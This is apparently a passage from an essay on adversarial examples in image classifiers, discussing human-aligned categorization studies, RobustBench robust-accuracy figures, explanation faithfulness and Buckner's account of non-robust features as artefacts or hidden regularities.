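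Human vision is a more serious problem for the argument, because people resist most small perturbations without being trained on attacks. Veerabadran and colleagues list possible reasons, including richer visual experience, the many tasks that vision serves, knowledge of three-dimensional structure, and feedback connections in the brain. If networks could become robust in these ways, developers might not need to specify a perturbation budget. But evolution may have given people a preference for stable features, which would make human vision a weaker counterexample. The argument is sound for a classifier trained only for accuracy on one dataset, but it doesn't prove that every robust system needs an explicit human prior.

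Limiting the norm of a perturbation is also a crude way to capture what people mean by similarity. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested four highly robust ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the networks would classify it differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

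On the pictures designed for it, each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The networks had to average 50% by design, because a person who agrees with one of the two networks must disagree with the other. One of the four could still have matched people more often than the rest, but none clearly did.

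Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training directly controls how a network classifies images near its training photographs, but not images further away.

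### Robust accuracy compared with people

RobustBench ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its top CIFAR-10 entry for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. In 2017, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 45.8% robust accuracy at the same budget, against a weaker attack.

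The 2024 network was still in first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The second entry adds a step to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but another attack reduces this to 73.10%. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 98 networks in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024. The apparent standstill may therefore partly reflect a lack of new submissions.

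In a small evaluation by Bartoldson and colleagues, people reportedly classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly. If that is right, the best network is about 16 points behind people, though it is 26 points short of a perfect score. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also found that changes within 8/255 sometimes alter the class that people see. This was a preliminary observation about one type of network, but it suggests that some attacks counted as successful produce images whose original labels are no longer clearly right.

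The gap between people and networks also appears with other changes to images. In the experiments with geometric patterns at half opacity, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right.

### Faithful and meaningful explanations

Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that an explanation of a standard network can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. Many methods for showing what a network responds to add constraints that make the results look natural. If the network relies partly on patterns that people can't recognise, those constraints hide some of what it uses. Ilyas and colleagues therefore propose that developers change how they train networks, not just how they explain them.

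This is persuasive for explanations made of pictures, but too strong as a general rule. A researcher might explain that a network relies on a faint texture found mainly in photographs of frogs. That explanation could be accurate and understandable even if nobody can see the texture. Adversarial training may also be only a partial remedy, since Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks still classify many pictures differently from people.

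### Artefacts or regularities beyond human perception

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asked whether science should rely on features that people can't understand. He argued that the choice between signal and noise leaves out a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives real information about where the light is, but it comes from the camera, not from an object in the scene. Non-robust features could similarly result from the way networks process images.

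These features could also be real regularities that human senses miss. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. Buckner suggests that networks may predict how proteins fold using complex patterns of this kind, in which case avoiding them would hold science back.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green. It has also been "grue", an invented word that means green before a certain future date or blue after it. Goodman asked why people should expect future emeralds to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives people some reason to trust the features they notice, but no reason to think other features are useless.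 The same reasoning applies to the human preference for robust features.

Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, which later results from Gaziv and colleagues make doubtful. But his distinction still matters for features that people can't recognise, and he proposes several ways to apply it. Researchers could sort the features into types and identify which design choices produce each type. Goh's mixture of a useful feature and a useless one, for example, would not be worth keeping, because the useful feature works just as well alone. Researchers could also check whether very different methods find the same feature. The evidence so far is mixed, since attacks transfer well between many convolutional networks but often poorly between learning paradigms.

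Buckner's other test is whether changing a feature has the effects one would expect if it were real. This is hard to apply to photographs, because editing the pixels of an ear or a faint texture never changes the animal itself. Researchers would have to trace a pattern to its source. A wildlife survey could reasonably rely on a pattern that comes from the animal's fur, but one that comes from the camera may stop working when the survey changes cameras.
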